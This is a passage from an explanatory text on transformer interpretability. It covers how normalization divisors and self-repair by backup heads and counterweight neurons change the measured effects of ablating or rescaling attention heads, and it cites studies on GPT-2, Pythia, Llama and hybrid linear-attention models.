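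| Equal errors, aligned | 19% | 75% | 100% |
| One error three times the others, orthogonal, largest first | 50% | 72% | 100% |
| All ten essential and completely broken | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Six errors of +1 and four of −1, negative ones first | −125% | −525% | 100% |

When components are corrected one after another, a steady rise in the share of the gap closed suggests that the error is spread across them. A flat line followed by a jump suggests that some components depend on each other, and a fall below zero suggests that errors had been cancelling. The order of correction affects the curve, especially when errors cancel, so it is worth trying several orders.

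Other checks separate a spread-out error from a mistake in the repair itself:

- To test for a wrong target, replace the whole residual stream after the head's layer with the intact one, at every position. If the later layers are undamaged, this closes the gap completely. If restoring only the head's intact output makes the loss worse, that output is the wrong target while the rest of the stream remains damaged.
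- To test for a wrong direction, let every position have its own best factor. If this closes much more of the gap than one shared factor, the sizes were wrong by different amounts. If it still fails while copying the full intact output works, the direction is wrong.
- To test for a wrong component, both restore the head in the damaged model and damage it in the intact one. If neither changes the loss, the head probably doesn't matter on these texts. If only the damage has an effect, the head probably needs other components that are also broken.
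- To check that a gain comes from the right content, copy in the head's output from an unrelated text, or add a random vector as long as the correction. If either works as well, the gain came from disturbing the model.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* used several of these controls, including wrong sources and random directions of matching length. It also chose its interventions on one set of inputs, typically 300, and measured the results on another, typically 500.

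The number of random comparison sets also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. With $n$ random sets and a standard correction for $m$ tests, the minimum is $m/(n+1)$. The study had planned 100 random sets of heads for nine tests, so the minimum would have been 9/101, or about 0.089. Even the strongest effect could not have passed the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers raised the number of sets to 400.

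## How do normalization and self-repair change the result?

Rescaling a head also changes the contributions of other components. Normalization divides the whole residual stream by its size, so changing one output alters every other output's share of the normalized stream. Later components may also respond to the change and offset part of it.

### One output, one shared divisor

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. One head writes 3 into the first, and the rest of the model writes 4 into the second. RMSNorm divides both by $\sqrt{(3^2+4^2)/2} = 3.54$, so the next layer receives (0.85, 1.13).

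Doubling the head's output gives (6, 4). The divisor rises to 5.10, so the next layer receives (1.18, 0.78). The head's coordinate grows by 39% instead of 100%, and the other shrinks by 31% although its value before normalization is still 4. Removing the head gives (0, 4), which normalizes to (0, 1.41), so the other coordinate grows by 25%.

How strong this effect is depends on what the rest of the model has written:

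| Second coordinate | Change in the head's coordinate when its output doubles | Change in the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.7% | −50% |
| 4 | +39% | −31% |
| 40 | +98% | −0.8% |

If the head supplies almost all of the residual stream, normalization cancels most of the effect of doubling its output, and the main effect is to halve the contribution of everything else. The head's contribution to the next layer's input nearly doubles if it supplies very little of the stream.

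In practice a head's output is rarely at right angles to the rest. If $r$ is the rest of the stream and $h$ the head output, the squared length after rescaling by $\lambda$ is

$$\|r+\lambda h\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\lambda\, r\cdot h + \lambda^2\|h\|^2$$

Suppose a head's output has length 0.5 and the rest of the residual stream has length 10. Removing the head shortens the stream by 4.8% if the two point the same way, but by only 0.1% if they are at right angles. If the head's output opposes the rest, removing it lengthens the stream, so normalization shrinks everything else. Normalization uses a separate divisor at each position, so rescaling the head by one factor can have all of these effects within a single text.

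### What the divisor does to the prediction

The last normalization comes just before the model computes its logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this does to an ablation. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. Suppose an ablation changes the direct effect by $\Delta DE$ and the final divisor from $S$ to $S'$. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

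$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

For example, suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, rather than the −0.5 expected from the direct effect. More than half of the expected loss disappears without any other component compensating for the missing head.

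This increase in the logit does not necessarily reduce the loss. A smaller divisor enlarges the differences between all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicted. This lowers the loss where the prediction was right and raises it where it was wrong. Rushing and Nanda mostly looked at the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect on the correct answer was largest, and the model is probably right more often than usual at those positions. The benefit could be much smaller when averaged over a whole text.

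For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the normalization divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Attention and MLP in a Pythia layer read the same input, so no attention head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it, and only normalization could have caused this.

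Zero ablation affects the loss both by removing the head's output and by changing the normalization divisor. Scaling the output by 0.9 instead changes the divisor by only about a tenth as much when the output is small relative to the residual stream and points in a similar direction.

### Holding the divisor fixed

Changing the residual stream but still dividing by its original size separates the two effects. The most extreme case is deleting the first token's massive activations, which supply most of its vector's length. In the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate of 3,000, deleting that coordinate makes the others 47 times larger than before when they reach the next layer. Dividing by the original size would keep them as small as they were.

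Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, ran this test on models that mix ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute and compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. The first token's massive activations peak just before each ordinary attention layer. The researchers set the token's four largest coordinates to zero at those points. The table shows average accuracy on four retrieval tasks for two models in which every third layer uses ordinary attention.

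| Condition | 340M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four random coordinates deleted | 29.3% | 47.1% |
| Four largest replaced by their average over the prompt | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four largest deleted | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four largest deleted, divisor frozen | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the smaller model, freezing the normalization divisor recovered 44% of the accuracy lost to the deletion, so the enlargement of the other coordinates had caused much of the loss. In the larger model, freezing it lowered accuracy by another 6.6 percentage points, so the enlargement had reduced the damage there.

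Results vary even more on single tasks. On one task, extracting fields from documents, freezing the divisor raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 30%, almost its intact level, but lowered the larger model's from 41% to 20%. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per task and a standard error of up to four percentage points for each score.

Both kinds of deletion give the model inputs unlike those it normally receives. Ordinary deletion enlarges content that the heads normally receive much more weakly, while the frozen version leaves the first token with a very short vector. The random control matches the number of deleted coordinates but not their size. Su and colleagues looked for other coordinates of similar size and found none. The four largest remaining coordinates were typically 7% as long as the deleted four in the smaller model and 17% as long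 in the larger one.

The frozen test also measures only accuracy, so it can't be used to calculate what fraction of a loss gap is recovered. It deletes features of the first token rather than a head's output, and a typical head changes the normalization divisor far less than those features do.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) changed each LayerNorm in GPT-2 to divide by a fixed number, the average spread over many tokens, instead of the token's own spread. Making this change everywhere at once ruined the model, so they made it one step at a time, starting with the inputs to the MLPs and ending with the final normalization, and fine-tuned briefly after each step.

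| GPT-2 model | Original loss | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison, because fine-tuning alone lowers the loss on this kind of text. Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by between 0.01 and 0.07, and longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this increase. GPT-2 can therefore predict text almost as well without adjusting the divisor to each token.

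The exception is GPT-2 XL on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, where the average loss without LayerNorm was 130. The median loss was only 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, so a very small number of sequences must have produced very large losses. Excluding sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data lowered the average to 2.40. A fixed divisor doesn't limit how large the logits can become, which may explain these failures.

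The first token's residual stream has a much larger spread than that of other tokens, and a fixed divisor passes this difference on in full. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulled the spread at every position towards a common target. They excluded the first token and end-of-text tokens when computing the target, so the penalty pushed the first token's spread towards that of ordinary tokens at the end of the model. The fine-tuning therefore changed more than the division, and a sink head may work differently in these models than in GPT-2.

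Removing LayerNorm also made direct logit attribution, a common measurement, exact. This method estimates a head's direct effect using the LayerNorm divisor from the intact run. Finding the true direct effect requires subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the divisor. In GPT-2 small, the estimate differed from the true effect by an average of 49%, and by 58% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without LayerNorm, the difference was zero because the divisor is constant.

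Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, did not become significantly more accurate when the normalization divisors were frozen. Most of its error must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and the MLPs. Estimating the best rescaling factor from the slope of the loss also uses gradients, so freezing the divisors would probably not make that estimate reliable either.

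### From the Hydra effect to single heads

Normalization changes the result of an ablation even when every other component's output stays the same. Self-repair here means that later components change their own outputs in response. *Interpretability in the Wild* described an early case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the heads that copy the right name were ablated. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* found compensation on a larger scale by ablating whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on factual prompts. It traced part of the effect to late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer and do so less when an earlier layer is ablated.

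Rushing and Nanda then tested individual heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. By this definition, the effect of the final divisor also counts as self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports self-repair for many late heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

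Besides normalization, a mechanism called anti-erasure contributes to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

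One of Rushing and Nanda's smaller experiments comes close to rescaling. They multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 medium by 1, 3 or 5 and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. The head then supported the correct token less, and the reduction grew in proportion to the factor. Even so, they concluded that self-repair as a whole was too noisy to have a single simple explanation.

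### Finding the backups

If a backup head does little in the intact model, ablating it there won't show that it is a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups.

In GPT-2 small on the name task, removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

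The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best score taken only from the intact model did so 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the method's figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from chance. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model was disturbed.

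To measure how much the backups contribute, the researchers removed the three main heads and held the backups at their outputs in the intact model. The lead fell by another 0.57, for a total of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond. The backups had therefore offset two thirds of the damage. This also helps explain why damaging L9H9, one of the main heads, had such a small effect in the earlier experiments on the same task.

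The evidence beyond this task is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

### Opposition in proportion to the signal

An ablation shows how a component responds to a disturbance of only one size, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds gradually. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varied the size of the disturbance. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claimed fact.

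In each model they found one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Let $a$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a'-a$, the dose $d$ sets the activation to

$$a(d) = m - \frac{d}{2}\,\Delta$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value from its partner. (The paper writes the dose as $\lambda$, which here stands for the rescaling factor.)

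The dose is not the same as a rescaling factor. Multiplying the activation by $\lambda$ amounts to a dose of

$$d = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{2m}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which takes it well past the value for "false". On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. The same ablation can therefore weaken the signal on one text and strengthen it on another. The dose equals the rescaling factor only if the midpoint is zero.

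The researchers then measured how much each later neuron, or part of a head's output, supports the correct verdict at each dose. They call this contribution $E_r$ and find that it follows a straight line:

$$E_r(d) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\, d$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the early neurons carry no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how that contribution changes with their signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. One counterweight in Mistral 7B has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at a dose of 0, but has almost no effect at a dose of −1.

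Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers chose components whose output directions promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Below −1, most of the responses levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

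The early neurons account for 53% to 57% of the verdict, according to the paper. This figure compares the intact model with one in which their signal is inverted. If the response is linear, inverting a signal changes the verdict twice as much as removing it, so removal would reduce the verdict by only about a quarter, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

On this account, self-repair occurs because the counterweights oppose the signal even before an ablation, and removing the signal removes their opposition. The same law held for seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the name task in GPT-2 small, and all seven were counterweights.

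This fits the results on backup heads, despite the different wording. In Gong and colleagues' proof, a perfectly dormant backup contributes $1-q$, where $q$ is the strength of the main signal. This is a straight line with intercept 1 and slope −1 that happens to reach zero in the intact model. A head can therefore look dormant and still respond in proportion to changes in the main signal. The noise that Rushing and Nanda found is also compatible with the law, since they looked at single tokens in varied text, while the lines describe averages over hundreds of similar prompts.

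### What a standing counterweight does to a repair

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and later components subtract 0.4 in response, for a net effect of 0.6. If damage halves the head's output, the later components subtract only 0.2, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it would lose without their response. Doubling the head's output then restores the 0.3. The later components reduce the effects of the damage and the repair equally, so if nothing else is damaged, the recovered fraction is still 100%.

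If a backup instead switched on only after the head had lost most of its output, halving that output would do the full 0.5 of damage, while removing the head entirely might do less than 0.5. We could then infer very little about mild rescaling from ablation results.

Damage to the counterweights changes the best scaling factor for the head. If they subtract only 0.2 when the head is intact, the net effect is 0.8 instead of 0.6. Rescaling the head by 0.75 then restores 0.6, even though the head was never damaged. Someone who finds the best factor by minimising the loss could therefore blame the head for damage to the counterweights.

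### How much of self-repair is normalization?

The studies give very different figures for the role of normalization:

| Study | Intervention | Due to normalization | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on another text | About 30% | The head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Remove three heads | About 20% | The growth in the backups' ablation effects |
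| Ahmad and colleagues | Give one or two neurons the value from the opposite statement, or go beyond it | At most 4.5% | The change in a later neuron's contribution |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the interventions. Deleting an output that points along the residual stream shortens the stream, so normalization enlarges everything else. Giving a neuron its opposite value replaces the old output, and a large enough replacement lengthens the stream again. Ahmad and colleagues say that their low figure does not carry over to deletions, which still require a control for normalization.

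The figures are also shares of different things. On false statements in Gemma 2 9B, giving the neurons their opposite values shrank the final divisor, which enlarged all the logits by 8%. Rushing and Nanda would count this boost to the existing logits as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues ask only how much the divisor distorts the contribution of one later neuron. A positive divisor can't reverse a contribution's sign, so it can't explain why many of their counterweights changed sign.

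The 30% figure is the least certain. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging because the raw ratios were extreme. They note the average could mean that normalization offsets more than the head's whole effect on 30% of tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same figure as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

The strongest evidence on backup heads comes from Gong and colleagues, who repeated their test with all the divisors frozen. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The method then ranked a backup above a non-backup head 98% of the time, up from 94%. Normalization had therefore made many unrelated heads look slightly more important, but it had not created the backups.

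### What would have to hold for sink heads

These experiments concern heads and neurons that carry a signal for a particular task, so the results would apply to a sink head only if several conditions held.

- **The head must affect the divisor.** Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer can shorten the residual stream by about 5%. A head whose output is a tenth as long and equally aligned with the stream would shorten it by about 0.5%. With a logit of 15, that would change the prediction by less than 0.1. Rescaling hundreds of sink heads together could have a much larger effect.
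- **Its output must vary.** The dose scale needs a contrast between two inputs. If a sink head's output along some direction is 0.20 on one text and 0.21 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of about 41 in size, far outside the range where the law holds. For a head that adds nearly the same vector everywhere, one would have to measure the response to $\lambda$ directly. A head that acts as a gate is a better candidate, because its output varies from position to position.
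- **Later components must read that output.** A counterweight can respond only to something that reaches it. Later layers may well have adapted to a sink head's constant output, but this doesn't mean that any of them would replace it. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that induction heads, which often look like idle sink heads on ordinary text, do not undergo self-repair.
- **The effect must reach the loss.** A verdict or a choice between two names depends on a few logits at one position, whereas the loss covers every position.

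Researchers could test these conditions by running the sweep proposed earlier twice, once with ordinary normalization and once with every divisor frozen at its value before the change. A difference between the two loss curves would show the effect of normalization. A third run could keep the divisors frozen and also freeze the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values before the change. Comparing it with the second run would show how much those heads and MLPs respond, and whether they respond gradually or only after a large change.
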